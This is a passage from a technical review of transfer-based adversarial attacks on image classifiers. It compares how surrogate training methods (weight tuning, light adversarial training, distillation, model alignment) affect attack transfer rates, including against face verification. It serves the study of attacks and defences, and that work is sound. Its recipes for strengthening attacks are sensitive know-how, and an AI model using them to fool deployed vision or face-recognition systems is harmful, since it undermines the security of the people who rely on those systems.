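1. Move the weights a little uphill on this loss, compute the gradient there, and use it to update the original weights, much as in SAM. The uphill step is 0.005 times the gradient, so its length varies instead of being fixed at ρ.
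2. Sample 20 random images around $x'_t$. For each, compute one gradient there and another a short step away, and average them all.
3. Add the result to a momentum term and move the image by the sign of that term, within the budget.

After the last step, the attacker restores the original weights for the next image.

The image update raises the surrogate's loss, while the weight update trains the surrogate to resist the current noise. The attack must therefore find noise that still works after the surrogate has adapted. This resembles adversarial training on a single image, and it also gives the attack a slightly different network at each step, as ghost networks do. Either effect could improve transfer even if the weights are no flatter.

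Chen and colleagues used 1,000 images, ten steps and a budget of 16/255. The table compares AWT with the momentum attack and with the better of PGN and NCS, two earlier attacks that search for flat regions in input space. All figures are transfer rates in percent.

| Surrogate | ViT-B/16: momentum | Best of PGN and NCS | AWT | VGG-16: momentum | Best of PGN and NCS | AWT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
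| ResNet-50 | 11.7 | 49.2 | 59.5 | 40.4 | 80.2 | 85.4 |
| ResNet-101 | 18.5 | 63.0 | 67.8 | 46.9 | 82.1 | 84.8 |
| Inception-v3 | 13.4 | 38.2 | 39.2 | 39.5 | 71.6 | 74.8 |

Most of AWT's improvement over momentum comes from methods that PGN and NCS already use. Its lead over PGN and NCS is largest with the ResNet-50 surrogate. With Inception-v3, the lead is small, and NCS does slightly better than AWT against ResNet-101 and the transformer DeiT-B.

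The team also added the weight tuning alone to four attacks that transform the image, which isolates its effect better. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, tuning raised the transfer rate by 3 to 19 points for every attack on all nine targets. For an attack that averages gradients over rescaled copies of the image, the rate on ViT-B/16 rose from 18.6% to 31.6%.

Tuning requires two extra backward passes through the weights at each step. This adds modestly to the computation of the full attack, which already computes 40 image gradients per step, but greatly to that of an attack that computes only one gradient. Each image also needs its own version of the surrogate, so an attacker can't tune one network and reuse it for a whole batch.

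The theory behind AWT is weaker than its results. Chen and colleagues link flatness in weight space to flatness in input space using the earlier argument that a small change to the image can match a small change to the weights. But their proof shows only that both changes have a small effect on the output, so it would hold even if the image didn't change. They also report a correlation of 0.93, across images, between the lengths of the weight gradient and the image gradient. Both gradients contain the derivative of the loss with respect to the network's output, which is small whenever the network is confident and correct. That shared factor could produce much of the correlation even if flatter weights didn't make the loss flatter in input space.

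Chen and colleagues also measured how much the surrogate's output on an adversarial example changes when they add random noise to the weights. Across 100 examples made on ResNet-50, those whose output changed less tended to do more damage to VGG-16 (the correlation was −0.64). But this measure doesn't rank the attacks reliably. At the smallest noise level, the output changed less for the momentum attack (0.193) than for PGN (0.224), although PGN fooled VGG-16 about twice as often. They attribute such discrepancies to having drawn only ten sets of noise.

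## Light adversarial training

SAM keeps a network's loss low when its weights change slightly. Adversarial training does the same for its images. Developers normally use it as a defence, but an attacker can also use it to prepare a surrogate. The objective is

$$\min_w\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon} L(x+\delta, y; w)\Big].$$

For each batch of images, the algorithm runs a short attack on the current network to approximate the inner maximum, then updates the weights to lower the loss on the altered images. The training budget ε limits the changes the network learns to resist. The attacker chooses a separate attack budget, which is usually much larger.

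### The rise and fall

In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) compared ResNet-50 surrogates trained on ImageNet with ten training budgets from 0 to 5. These budgets limit the L2 (straight-line) length of the change to each image, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. A training budget of 0.1, spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image, changes each value by only about 0.07 of a step on the usual 0 to 255 scale. By comparison, an attack budget of 16/255 per value allows an L2 length of about 24.

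The attacks were targeted and used 1,000 images, 300 steps and a perturbation budget of 16/255. They raised the chosen label's logit using momentum, random resizing and a smoothed gradient. The table shows the percentage of images to which the target model gave the chosen label.

| Target | Training budget 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 40.0 | 78.8 | 62.4 |
| Inception-v3 | 43.6 | 73.1 | 55.0 |
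| DenseNet-121 | 77.9 | 84.0 | 67.0 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 39.6 | 68.9 | 53.6 |
| ViT | 3.9 | 33.4 | 36.0 |
| CLIP | 0.4 | 11.2 | 26.7 |

The best training budget for a surrogate depends on the target and the attack. The success rate peaked at a budget of about 0.1 for all the convolutional targets and fell further as the budget rose above 1, but for the two transformers in the table, 1 was better than 0.1. When Springer and colleagues used the standard classification loss instead of the logit, 1 was better than 0.1 on eight of the ten targets, including six convolutional ones.

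To explain the peak, Springer and colleagues tested whether an attack on the surrogate also changes the target's internal features. They altered one image until the surrogate's last hidden layer responded to it much as it responded to a second image, then compared the target's responses to the two. With VGG-16 as the target, the cosine between the responses was 0.33 for an ordinary surrogate, 0.53 at a training budget of 0.1 and 0.33 at 5. They conclude that lightly trained networks rely on features that overlap with those of every ordinary network they tested, and suggest that heavily trained networks do not use many of the fragile features that ordinary networks use. But this test is a transfer attack, so it shows that more of the target's features change, but not why.

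The curve was different for adversarially trained targets. Examples from an ordinary surrogate did not transfer to targets trained with a budget of 3, but the success rate rose substantially as the surrogate's own training budget increased.

### A lower bound on transfer

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, explain the rise and fall by a trade-off between model smoothness and gradient similarity. Their measure of smoothness is the largest eigenvalue σ of the Hessian in input space, averaged over images, so a lower value means a smoother model. Gradient similarity is the cosine between the gradients of surrogate F and target G with respect to the image:

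$$S = \frac{\nabla_x \ell_F \cdot \nabla_x \ell_G}{\lVert\nabla_x \ell_F\rVert_2\,\lVert\nabla_x \ell_G\rVert_2}.$$

Both appear in a lower bound on the probability that an example transfers. Yang and colleagues had proved a bound of this kind in 2021 for the opposite purpose, to design ensembles that resist transfer. For an attack budget ε in L2 length, it has the form

$$\Pr(\text{transfer}) \ge (1-\alpha) - (\gamma_F+\gamma_G) - \frac{\epsilon(1+\alpha) - c_F(1-\alpha)}{\epsilon - c_G} - \frac{\epsilon(1-\alpha)}{\epsilon - c_G}\sqrt{2-2\underline{S}}.$$

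Here α limits the probability that the example fails on the surrogate itself, the γs are the two models' error rates on ordinary images, and $\underline{S}$ is the lowest gradient similarity on any image. Smoothness enters through

$$c_F = \min_{(x,y)} \frac{\min_{y'\ne y}\ell_F(x+\delta, y') - \ell_F(x,y) - \bar\sigma_F\,\epsilon^2/2}{\lVert\nabla_x \ell_F(x,y)\rVert_2},$$

where $\bar\sigma_F$ is the highest value of σ on any image. $c_F$ is the least distance that an example must move along the surrogate's gradient in order to fool it. The term $c_G$ is a distance along the target's gradient that is always enough to fool the target.

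An attack can fool a sharply curved surrogate by exploiting a bend in its loss that the gradient at the clean image doesn't reveal and that the target may not share. To fool a smooth surrogate, the attack has to move along the gradient. If the target's gradient points in a similar direction, this also raises the target's loss. Greater smoothness and gradient similarity therefore both raise the bound.

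However, the bound is too loose to predict transfer rates. Suppose both models are perfectly accurate, the attack always fools the surrogate and $c_G$ is close to zero. The right-hand side is then $c_F/\epsilon - \sqrt{2-2\underline{S}}$. Since $c_F$ can't exceed $\epsilon$, this is positive only if the similarity is above 0.5. Zhang and colleagues measured an average similarity of 0.141 between an ordinary ResNet-18 and VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. The bound is then at most −0.31, which is uninformative because a probability can't be negative.

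They also replaced Yang and colleagues' global limit on curvature with the curvature at the clean images. This is easier to measure, but the argument strictly requires the limit to hold all the way from the clean image to the adversarial one.

### How the training budget affects both factors

Adversarial training lowers the ordinary loss plus the largest rise in loss within the training budget. If the clean image is at a local minimum of the loss, this rise is about ½σε², where σ is the largest curvature and ε is the training budget, so training penalises the largest curvature. Away from a minimum, the slope also adds to the rise, so light adversarial training penalises large gradients as well. With a slope of 1, a curvature of 20 and a training budget of 0.05, the slope adds 0.05 to the loss and the curvature adds only 0.025.

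Zhang and colleagues measured both factors on ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50s fine-tuned on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. As the training budget grew, the largest eigenvalue fell steeply and then levelled off, because the models were already very smooth, while gradient similarity kept falling gradually. Transfer can therefore improve at small budgets, where smoothness rises quickly and little similarity is lost, and decline at larger ones, where similarity keeps falling with little further gain in smoothness.

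How much gradient similarity and smoothness matter depends on the attack budget. Across the CIFAR-10 surrogates, the correlation between gradient similarity and the transfer rate was 0.86 to 0.92 at 4/255, depending on the target, and fell to 0.59 to 0.82 at 16/255. The correlation between smoothness and the transfer rate rose from 0.42–0.61 to 0.70–0.77 over the same increase in budget. A short step mainly needs the right initial direction, but the gradient must also stay valid along a longer one.

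Together, the two factors accounted for 77% to 92% of the variance in transfer rates on CIFAR-10 and 69% to 85% on ImageNette. The researchers had trained some of these surrogates in ways that greatly reduced similarity, so the relationship might be weaker among surrogates that an attacker would seriously consider.

### Off-manifold images and data augmentation

Zhang and colleagues explain the loss of similarity by assuming that natural images lie on a low-dimensional surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible pixel values. Adversarial changes can push an image off this surface, and a larger training budget lets them push it further. The surrogate then learns from a different distribution than a target trained on ordinary photographs, so the two models' gradients diverge.

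They tested this indirectly, with other training methods that change the data. Mixup blends two images and their labels, CutMix pastes part of one image into another and mixes the labels, and Cutout masks out part of an image. They also tried label smoothing, which changes only the labels. On CIFAR-10, all four reduced gradient similarity with ordinary targets, and stronger settings usually reduced it more. Cutout had the smallest effect, and on ImageNette it made almost no difference.

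Data augmentation also reduced transfer. At 4/255 on CIFAR-10, ordinary surrogates had an average transfer rate of 55.2% over four targets. The weakest and strongest settings gave 52.6% and 37.8% with Cutout, 36.1% and 19.1% with Mixup, and 29.7% and 13.1% with CutMix. Surrogates trained with the strongest augmentations had the smallest gap between training and test accuracy, so better generalisation doesn't guarantee better transfer.

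One result supports the idea that the surrogate's and target's training data should match. When the target VGG-16 was also trained with Mixup, its gradient similarity was 0.160 with a Mixup surrogate and 0.038 with an ordinary one. However, the experiments don't show that off-manifold images are the cause. Mixup and CutMix do the most harm, but they also change the labels, which adversarial training doesn't. Cutout does the least harm, even though it often makes the images very unnatural, and it leaves the labels alone. A direct test would compare training on adversarial examples that stay on the manifold with training on ones that leave it.

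Zhang and colleagues suspect that strong augmentation also explains why vision transformers are often poor surrogates. At a perturbation budget of 16/255, 37.6% of the adversarial examples made with an ordinary ViT-B/16 fooled DenseNet-121, compared with 69.9% for a ViT-B/16 trained with SAM. But the ordinary transformer had also been pretrained on a larger dataset, so SAM, the data and the augmentation may all have contributed to the difference.

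### Input penalties and SAM

An attacker can also make a surrogate smoother without changing its training images. The input-gradient penalty adds the length of the loss gradient with respect to the image to the training loss:

$$L_{\text{IR}} = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\ell(f(x_i), y_i) + \lambda\lVert\nabla_x \ell(f(x_i), y_i)\rVert_2\right].$$

The Jacobian penalty instead adds $\lambda\lVert\nabla_x f(x_i)\rVert_F$, which limits how strongly all the logits respond to changes in the pixels. Zhang and colleagues compared these with SAM and a penalty on the loss gradient with respect to the weights. The table shows PGD transfer rates averaged over four targets for each dataset, and average gradient similarity with an ordinary VGG-16 on CIFAR-10.

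| Surrogate training | Gradient similarity | CIFAR-10, 4/255 | ImageNette, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.141 | 55.2% | 27.1% |
| Adversarial | 0.139 | 57.0% | 58.1% |
| Input-gradient penalty | 0.139 | 59.5% | 67.9% |
| Jacobian penalty | 0.185 | 74.2% | 69.8% |
| Weight-gradient penalty | 0.153 | 58.6% | 31.4% |
| SAM | 0.196 | 75.9% | 52.1% |
| SAM with input-gradient penalty | 0.153 | 61.7% | 78.1% |
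| SAM with Jacobian penalty | 0.219 | 81.0% | 77.3% |

The two input penalties made networks much smoother than the weight-space methods did, particularly on CIFAR-10. Flattening the loss in weight space therefore also flattens it in input space, but only slightly. SAM's advantage is gradient similarity. When surrogate and target had the same architecture, SAM was the only single method whose gradients were closer than ordinary training's to those of every other training method.

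Zhang and colleagues suggest that a SAM network may represent an average over many possible networks, as in the Bayesian attacks, but call this speculative. If they are right, SAM surrogates may transfer well for reasons largely unrelated to smoothness in input space.

On CIFAR-10 at 4/255, the three surrogates with the highest gradient similarity also transfer best, in the same order. This fits the correlations at small attack budgets. On ImageNette, adversarial training and both input penalties beat SAM, so smoothness seems to matter more there.

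Combining SAM with the Jacobian penalty improves on either method alone in both experiments. The input-gradient penalty is less reliable. It raises SAM's transfer rate by 26 points on ImageNette, but on CIFAR-10 it reduces similarity and, at this budget, lowers the transfer rate by 14 points. On ImageNette, the results for the input-gradient penalty alone varied widely between training runs, by as much as 16 points either way for one target.

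### LGV on an improved surrogate

Zhang and colleagues also applied LGV to their improved surrogates, again on CIFAR-10. At 4/255, a SAM surrogate had an average transfer rate of 76.0% over the four targets. The set of networks produced by LGV's extra training reached 70.4%. When the surrogate was trained with both SAM and the Jacobian penalty, LGV lowered the rate from 80.5% to 74.1%.

With SAM updates during the extra training, the SAM surrogate's rate instead rose to 80.6%. The same procedure reached 79.6% when it started from an ordinary network. The starting point therefore mattered much less than the update rule, which supports the idea that LGV's high learning rate moves the weights out of the region SAM found.

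LGV improved a SAM surrogate in Gubri and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, so it does not always hurt. But the CIFAR-10 result shows that many nearby networks can be a worse surrogate than one good network.

### Two studies of robust surrogates

Two studies from late 2025 seem to disagree about robust surrogates. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) report that adversarially trained models make stronger surrogates. They trained 36 architectures on ImageNet, using perturbations of up to 2/255 per pixel for adversarial training. They then attacked 16 targets using four small surrogate architectures, each with an ordinary and an adversarially trained version. Their attack, MIG, uses momentum and averages gradients over versions of the image that range from nearly black to full brightness.

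Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025) tested nine attacks on 181 models in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*. They took their defended models from RobustBench, a public collection of models ranked by resistance to attack. Their robust surrogate is the one with median robustness in each dataset. The table gives average error rates in percent.

| Experiment and attack budget | Targets | Unaltered images | Ordinary surrogate | Robust surrogate |
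|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awad and colleagues: ImageNet, 16/255 | Ordinary | 21.7 | 67.1 | 73.4 |
| | Robust | 35.7 | 51.9 | 86.8 |
| Fenaux and colleagues: ImageNet, 4/255 | Ordinary | 24.2 | 57.4 | 32.4 |
| | Robust | 28.3 | 30.0 | 32.6 |
| Fenaux and colleagues: CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ordinary | 6.0 | 77.4 | 26.8 |
| | Robust | 12.3 | 14.8 | 21.3 |

Like Springer and colleagues, both studies found that robust surrogates work better against robust targets. Their results differ for ordinary targets, with robust surrogates gaining six points in one study and losing 25 to 51 in the other. Even Awad and colleagues found that ordinary surrogates did better in five of the 32 pairings with ordinary targets. Four of these involved related architectures, such as DenseNet-121 attacking DenseNet-201.

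The rise-and-fall curve could explain much of this difference. A training budget of 2/255 allows every value in an image to change by that amount, which gives an L2 length of about 3. That is 30 times the budget that worked best for Springer and colleagues. At 3, the feature similarity they measured for convolutional targets had fallen most or all of the way back to the ordinary level, so a small gain is plausible.

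RobustBench tests its models at 4/255 on ImageNet and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, which correspond to lengths of about 6.1 and 1.7. These conversions are approximate because the two kinds of training budget limit changes differently. If developers trained the models for those budgets, many of them should be further into the range where transfer falls as the budget grows. On CIFAR-10, Springer and colleagues found that feature similarity peaked at a training budget of 0.03 to 0.05, and by 1 it was below the level for an ordinarily trained model on all ten targets.

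The attack budget probably matters too. In Zhang and colleagues' ImageNette experiments, adversarial training raised the average transfer rate by 5 points at 4/255, 31 at 8/255 and 38 at 16/255. In untargeted attacks on three commercial services, their more heavily trained surrogate did worse than an ordinary one at 8/255 but about as well or better at 16/255. Awad and colleagues attacked at 16/255 and Fenaux and colleagues at 4/255 on ImageNet, and the larger budget would favour robust surrogates in Awad and colleagues' study. Since the two studies also differ in training budget, their results can't separate the two effects.

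The choice of attack is a less likely explanation, because in the second study ordinary surrogates beat the median robust surrogate on ordinary targets in 17 of 18 combinations of attack and dataset. However, the study's nine attacks did not include MIG.

Fenaux and colleagues also examined whether a surrogate's degree of robustness affects transfer. They chose ten defended CIFAR-10 models, one from each tenth of the robustness ranking, and used them to attack the other defended models. The correlation between robustness and transfer was between −0.5 and 0.5 for all nine attacks. Awad and colleagues compared robust surrogates with ordinary ones and didn't vary the training budget, so the two results are compatible.

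The test is also weak evidence that robustness makes no difference. With only ten surrogates, a correlation of 0.5 could easily arise by chance, and a linear correlation can miss a rise followed by a fall. The models also differed in architecture and training method. None of the targets was an ordinary model, so the test provides little evidence about the peak that Springer and colleagues found.

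LGV is the main exception in the results of Fenaux and colleagues. With the most robust CIFAR-10 surrogate, it fooled ordinary targets 95.5% of the time, while no other attack exceeded 32.8%. They believe that LGV's extra training removes the surrogate's robustness, much as it seems to undo the benefits of SAM. Losing that robustness helps against ordinary targets, but LGV fooled defended targets only 16.1% of the time with the same surrogate, compared with 27.8% for the best attack.

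## Self-distillation and training on soft labels

An attacker can also improve a surrogate by changing its training labels. In distillation, a student network learns to reproduce the probabilities that a trained teacher network gives to every class. Developers mainly use this to compress a large network into a smaller one. In self-distillation, the teacher and student have the same architecture, so the student is no smaller, but it learns from different labels than the teacher did.

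### What a soft label changes

A hard label gives the true class a probability of 1 and every other class 0. A soft label spreads the probability over several classes. For a photograph of a cat, a teacher model might assign 70% to cat, 25% to dog and 5% to truck. Label smoothing also produces soft labels, but it divides a fixed share of the probability equally among the wrong classes, whatever the image shows.

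If the label gives class i the probability $q_i$ and the student gives it $p_i$, the loss and its slope with respect to the student's logit $z_i$ are

$$L = -\sum_i q_i \log p_i, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = p_i - q_i.$$

Suppose the student currently gives the cat 90% and the other two classes 5% each. Training moves each logit against its slope.

| Label | Cat, dog, truck | Slopes | Cat's final lead over dog, truck |
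|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 1, 0, 0 | −0.10, 0.05, 0.05 | No limit |
| Teacher's | 0.70, 0.25, 0.05 | 0.20, −0.20, 0 | 1.03, 2.64 |
| Smoothed | 0.70, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.20, −0.10, −0.10 | 1.54, 1.54 |

Training on the hard label makes the student more and more confident. Both soft labels make it less confident, but the teacher's label moves probability only to the dog, while label smoothing moves it equally to the dog and the truck.

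This difference also affects the attack. An untargeted attack raises the loss for the true class y, and its gradient is

$$\nabla_x L = -\sum_{j\ne y} p_j\,\nabla_x (z_y - z_j).$$

The attack weights each wrong class in proportion to its probability. It initially gives the dog class five times as much weight as the truck class on a surrogate that has matched the teacher, but equal weight on a smoothed surrogate. If the target also represents cats as more similar to dogs than to trucks, the surrogate that matched the teacher probably gives the better attack direction.

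### Dark surrogate models

Yang, Xiao and Yu (2022), in *Boosting the Adversarial Transferability of Surrogate Models with Dark Knowledge*, train surrogates on a teacher's probabilities alone. "Dark knowledge" is an established name for the information in those probabilities. The student starts from random weights and minimises

$$\mathrm{CE}\big(S(f(\tilde x;\theta_0)),\; S(f(\tilde x;\theta))\big),$$

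where CE is the cross-entropy loss above, S is the softmax function, $\theta_0$ are the teacher's fixed weights and $\tilde x$ is an altered training image.

The images need altering because a teacher trained on hard labels gives almost hard labels to its own training images. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 teacher was almost completely confident about nearly all of its training images. Yang and colleagues therefore use CutMix to combine images and have the teacher label the result. Standard CutMix sets the label by area, so if a patch from a dog photograph covers 30% of a cat photograph, the label is 30% dog, even if the patch shows only grass. The teacher's label depends on the features it detects in the combined image, and can include classes other than cat and dog.

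On CIFAR-10, self-distillation without CutMix changed the single-step transfer rate by −1.8 to +3.1 percentage points across six pairs of models. With CutMix, the gains were 18 to 27 points.

The ImageNet tests used a perturbation budget of 16/255 and an attack that combines momentum with random resizing and two modifications of the gradient. They covered nine targets, six of them defended. The table gives average transfer rates for ResNet-18 surrogates.

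| Training images | Labels | Average transfer rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Hard | 60.4% |
| Cutout | Hard | 58.4% |
| Mixup | Mixed in proportion | 53.5% |
| CutMix | Mixed by area | 52.0% |
| CutMix | ResNet-18 teacher's | 78.3% |

Replacing the area-based labels of CutMix images with the teacher's labels added 26 points. On ImageNet, soft labels also helped without image mixing, because the teacher was less confident on that dataset. Transfer fell as Yang and colleagues blended in a larger share of hard labels.

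They also tried different teachers, always with CutMix. These are averages over the same nine targets.

| Surrogate | Ordinary training | ResNet-18 teacher | DenseNet-121 teacher | MobileNetV2 teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 60.4% | 78.3% | 71.9% | 81.6% |
| DenseNet-121 | 60.0% | 90.2% | 79.6% | 87.6% |
| MobileNetV2 | 50.9% | 72.2% | 59.6% | 60.8% |

Self-distillation beat ordinary training by 10 to 20 points, but for each surrogate, a teacher with a different architecture did even better. Yang and colleagues do not establish what makes a good teacher.

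A student can also gain some of the advantage of a lightly adversarially trained teacher. When the teacher was a ResNet-18 trained this way, the student's targeted success rates were 7 to 18 points higher than the teacher's, although the student was trained without adversarial images. An attacker who can download a suitable teacher therefore doesn't need to do adversarial training.

The method also worked on face verification. In a dodging attack, the attacker tries to make the system treat two photographs of one person as different people. Against ArcFace, the success rate rose from 77.4% to 84.2% with soft labels, and to 90.3% when CutMix was added.

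Yang and colleagues did not measure flatness in weight space or input space, so their results show that the labels matter but not whether flatness is the reason.

### Aligning a finished surrogate with another model

Ma, Farahmand and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Model Alignment*, start from a trained surrogate and fine-tune it for one epoch to match a second network, which they call the witness model. They minimise the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. In its usual form for distillation, this is

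$$\sum_i q_i \log\frac{q_i}{p_i},$$

where q now comes from the witness. Because the witness is fixed, this differs from the cross-entropy loss only by a constant and has the same slopes, $p_i - q_i$.

The table shows transfer rates in percent for a ResNet-50 surrogate, using 20 steps of PGD at 4/255. The ResNet-50 witness is a separately trained copy of the same architecture.

| Witness | VGG-19 | DenseNet-121 | Inception-v3 | ViT-B/16 | Swin |
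|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5 | 50.6 | 36.1 | 18.9 | 22.7 |
| ResNet-18 | 67.9 | 78.5 | 55.2 | 20.5 | 32.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 50.1 | 59.6 | 40.8 | 19.3 | 25.3 |
| ResNet-101 | 47.1 | 55.0 | 39.7 | 19.0 | 24.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | 33.4 | 37.8 | 27.6 | 17.7 | 18.5 |

All four witnesses involve one epoch of fine-tuning, yet the rate against DenseNet-121 ranges from 37.8% to 78.5%. Extra training alone can't explain that.

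Ma and colleagues suggest that small witnesses work better because they lack the capacity to learn features that other models don't share. Size can't be the whole explanation, though. DenseNet-121 has fewer parameters than ResNet-18, but using it as a witness raised the rate against VGG-19 by 8 points, compared with 24 for ResNet-18. It was also the worse teacher in Yang and colleagues' experiments.

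Transformer witnesses made convolutional surrogates worse against nearly all convolutional targets. Ma and colleagues argue that a convolutional network can't easily learn a transformer's features. They had trained their transformers with label smoothing, Mixup and CutMix, which may also have contributed by making the witness's probabilities less useful.

A ViT-B/16 surrogate, by contrast, improved with every witness. With DenseNet-121 as the witness, its success rate rose from 21.2% to 43.1% against Swin and from 51.3% to 82.5% against another ViT-B/16. Some of this gain may come from leaving out Mixup and CutMix during the alignment epoch.

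Alignment can also beat an ensemble of the same two networks. Adversarial examples made on a ResNet-50 aligned with ResNet-18 fooled VGG-19 90.6% of the time, compared with 75.9% for examples made on the original ResNet-50 and the ResNet-18 together.

### The loss surface before and after alignment

Ma and colleagues measured flatness in input space, but not in weight space, on 1,000 ImageNet images. The table shows the length of the loss gradient and the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian for the ResNet-50 before and after alignment with ResNet-18.

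| Images | Gradient before | Gradient after | Eigenvalue before | Eigenvalue after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.056 | 0.032 | 4.16 | 1.25 |
| With random noise | 0.057 | 0.032 | 4.34 | 1.27 |
| After a PGD attack | 0.453 | 0.171 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The aligned model is clearly smoother around clean images. The eigenvalues after an attack are harder to interpret. If they are the largest positive eigenvalues, they measure upward curvature, but the loss around a sharp peak curves downwards. Ma and colleagues also plotted flatter peaks after alignment, but for a single image, which they chose because its adversarial example transferred only after alignment.

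Part of the fall in gradient length may come from a change in the scale of the logits. In a two-class network, the attack's gradient is $-(1-p)\nabla m$, where p is the true class's probability and m is its logit minus the other class's. Once the attack has succeeded and p is close to 0, halving all the logits roughly halves this gradient. The signs of its components stay the same, so an attack that uses only the signs takes exactly the same steps. With more classes, the steps are only approximately the same, but a network can still become smoother by this measure without becoming a much better surrogate.

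Alignment also raised the average cosine similarity between the surrogate's and witness's input gradients from 0.043 to 0.096. Because smoothness and gradient similarity improved together, the transfer results can't show how much each contributed.

### Label smoothing and what a teacher adds

Label smoothing makes networks smoother but makes their gradients less similar to those of ordinary target models. Zhang and colleagues, who describe this trade-off in their work on light adversarial training, moved 10% to 50% of each label's probability to the wrong classes. The more they moved, the smoother the networks became in input space on both datasets. The table gives PGD transfer rates averaged over four targets.

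| Probability moved | CIFAR-10, 4/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | ImageNette, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 93.8% | 59.1% |
| 10% | 34.7% | 65.4% | 26.5% |
| 50% | 33.4% | 69.0% | 19.0% |

Even the weakest setting causes a drop of 20 to 33 points. *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) found that adversarial examples from an ordinary network still fooled a label-smoothed one, and concluded that smoothing changes the gradient's direction without removing the vulnerability to such examples. The smoothed network's gradient would then be a poor guide for attacking other networks.

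Unlike uniform smoothing, a teacher's probabilities carry information about which classes a particular image resembles. The CutMix results suggest that this information matters, but the teacher also corrects the proportions of the two pasted classes, which could explain some of the gain. A direct test would keep the teacher's probability for the true class and shuffle the rest among the wrong classes. If transfer stayed high, the information about resemblance would not be the reason for the gain.

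Another experiment by Ma and colleagues suggests that matching probabilities isn't essential. They used Embedding Graph Alignment to align the ResNet-50 with the ResNet-18's features in the layer before the classifier. This raised the transfer rate by 29 points against DenseNet-121 and 22 against Inception-v3, compared with 28 and 19 for matching probabilities. Two other ways of matching features gained less than ten points on every target. Soft labels may therefore help mainly because the surrogate learns features that another network uses, and the smoother loss may be a side effect.

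### Several teachers for one student

Distillation can also pack an ensemble into one surrogate, so that the attack needs only one network's gradient at each step. Yang and colleagues describe a 2020 method by Cui and colleagues that trains the student on

$$\tilde y = \frac{\beta}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} S(F_i(x)) + (1-\beta)\,e_y,$$

the average probabilities of M teachers $F_i$, blended with the hard label $e_y$.

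*Teach Me to Trick* (Pradhan, Shiwakoti and Bathuri, 2025) tested a similar idea on CIFAR-10. Its ResNet-18 student learned from a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-161, either switching teachers every four epochs or matching both at once. The only target was GoogLeNet. The root-mean-square pixel change was about 25/255, more than a budget of 16/255 allows.

| Surrogate | FGSM | PGD, ten steps | Time for 10,000 PGD examples |
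|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 78% | 93% | 70 s |
| DenseNet-161 | 76% | 91% | 140 s |
| Both teachers as an ensemble | 77% | 96% | 201 s |
| Student, switching teachers | 86% | 95% | 33 s |
| Student, both at once | 83% | 93% | 32 s |

The student, a ResNet-18, nearly matches the ensemble under PGD and takes a sixth of the time, not counting its training. But the student is faster because it is small, and the comparison doesn't include an ordinarily trained ResNet-18, so it doesn't show that distillation improved transfer.

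The temperature tests are more informative. The temperature divides the teacher's logits before the softmax, so higher values give more even probabilities. At a temperature of 5, the cat label of 70%, 25% and 5% becomes about 42%, 34% and 25%. Raising the temperature from 1 to 5 lowered the PGD transfer rate in all eight comparisons, by 1 to 10 points. This fits the poor results of uniform smoothing, although raising the temperature preserves the teacher's ranking of the classes. Giving the hard label a weight of 30% had no consistent effect, changing the rate by −3 to +2 points. Pradhan and colleagues plotted decision boundaries around one image but did not measure flatness.

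Ma and colleagues found little benefit from adding similar witnesses. Using four ResNet-18s instead of one raised the aligned ResNet-50's transfer rate by less than a point against VGG-19 and DenseNet-121, and by 2.6 points against Inception-v3 and Swin. By comparison, replacing a ResNet-101 witness with a single ResNet-18 had changed the rate against DenseNet-121 by 23 points.

An attacker who can query the target can use it as the teacher. *Contract And Conquer* (2026) distils the target into a smaller surrogate and proves, under assumptions about that surrogate, that the attack will succeed within a fixed number of iterations. Because the method queries the target, it falls outside the transfer setting.

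## Whether flatness itself explains transfer

Many methods for building better surrogates flatten the loss, but most also change something else, such as the features the network learns or the number of networks the attack uses. If flatness is what improves transfer, two independent claims must both be true. A surrogate that is flat in weight space must produce adversarial examples that are flat in input space, and flat adversarial examples must fool other models more often than sharp ones.

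### From flat weights to flat examples

A small change to the first layer's weights can have the same effect as a small change to the image, which gives some reason to expect flatness in weight space to correlate with flatness in input space. But rescaling the weights in a way that leaves the network's function unchanged can change its sharpness in weight space without affecting the attack.

A tiny network with one input x, a ReLU and two positive weights a and b outputs abx for positive inputs. Its loss on a single training example, x = 1 with target 1, is ½(ab − 1)². Every pair of weights with ab = 1 is a minimum, and all these pairs compute the same function, so they have the same input gradients and adversarial examples. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian in weight space at these minima is a² + b², which is 2 for a = b = 1 but about 100 for a = 10 and b = 0.1. In 2017, Dinh and colleagues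 used this kind of rescaling to show that sharp minima can generalise well.

Flatness in weight space therefore can't determine flatness in input space on its own. Networks that share a training procedure probably have weights of similar scale, so the two could still be correlated. Flatness did increase in both spaces in the LGV experiments, but SAM made networks only slightly smoother in input space. On CIFAR-10, SAM still improved transfer more than an input-gradient penalty, which smoothed the networks far more. Much of SAM's benefit therefore probably doesn't come from flatter adversarial examples.

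### Searching for flat examples directly

An attacker can also leave the surrogate's weights alone and search for flat maxima in input space. This is a better test of whether flat examples transfer, because nothing about the surrogate changes. Reverse adversarial perturbation (RAP), which Qin and colleagues introduced in 2022, was an early attack of this kind. For an original image x and an altered image x′, its objective is

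$$\max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\min_{\lVert e\rVert_\infty\le\rho} L(x'+e,\,y).$$

The attack tries to raise the lowest loss within a distance ρ of the altered image. Each round has three parts:

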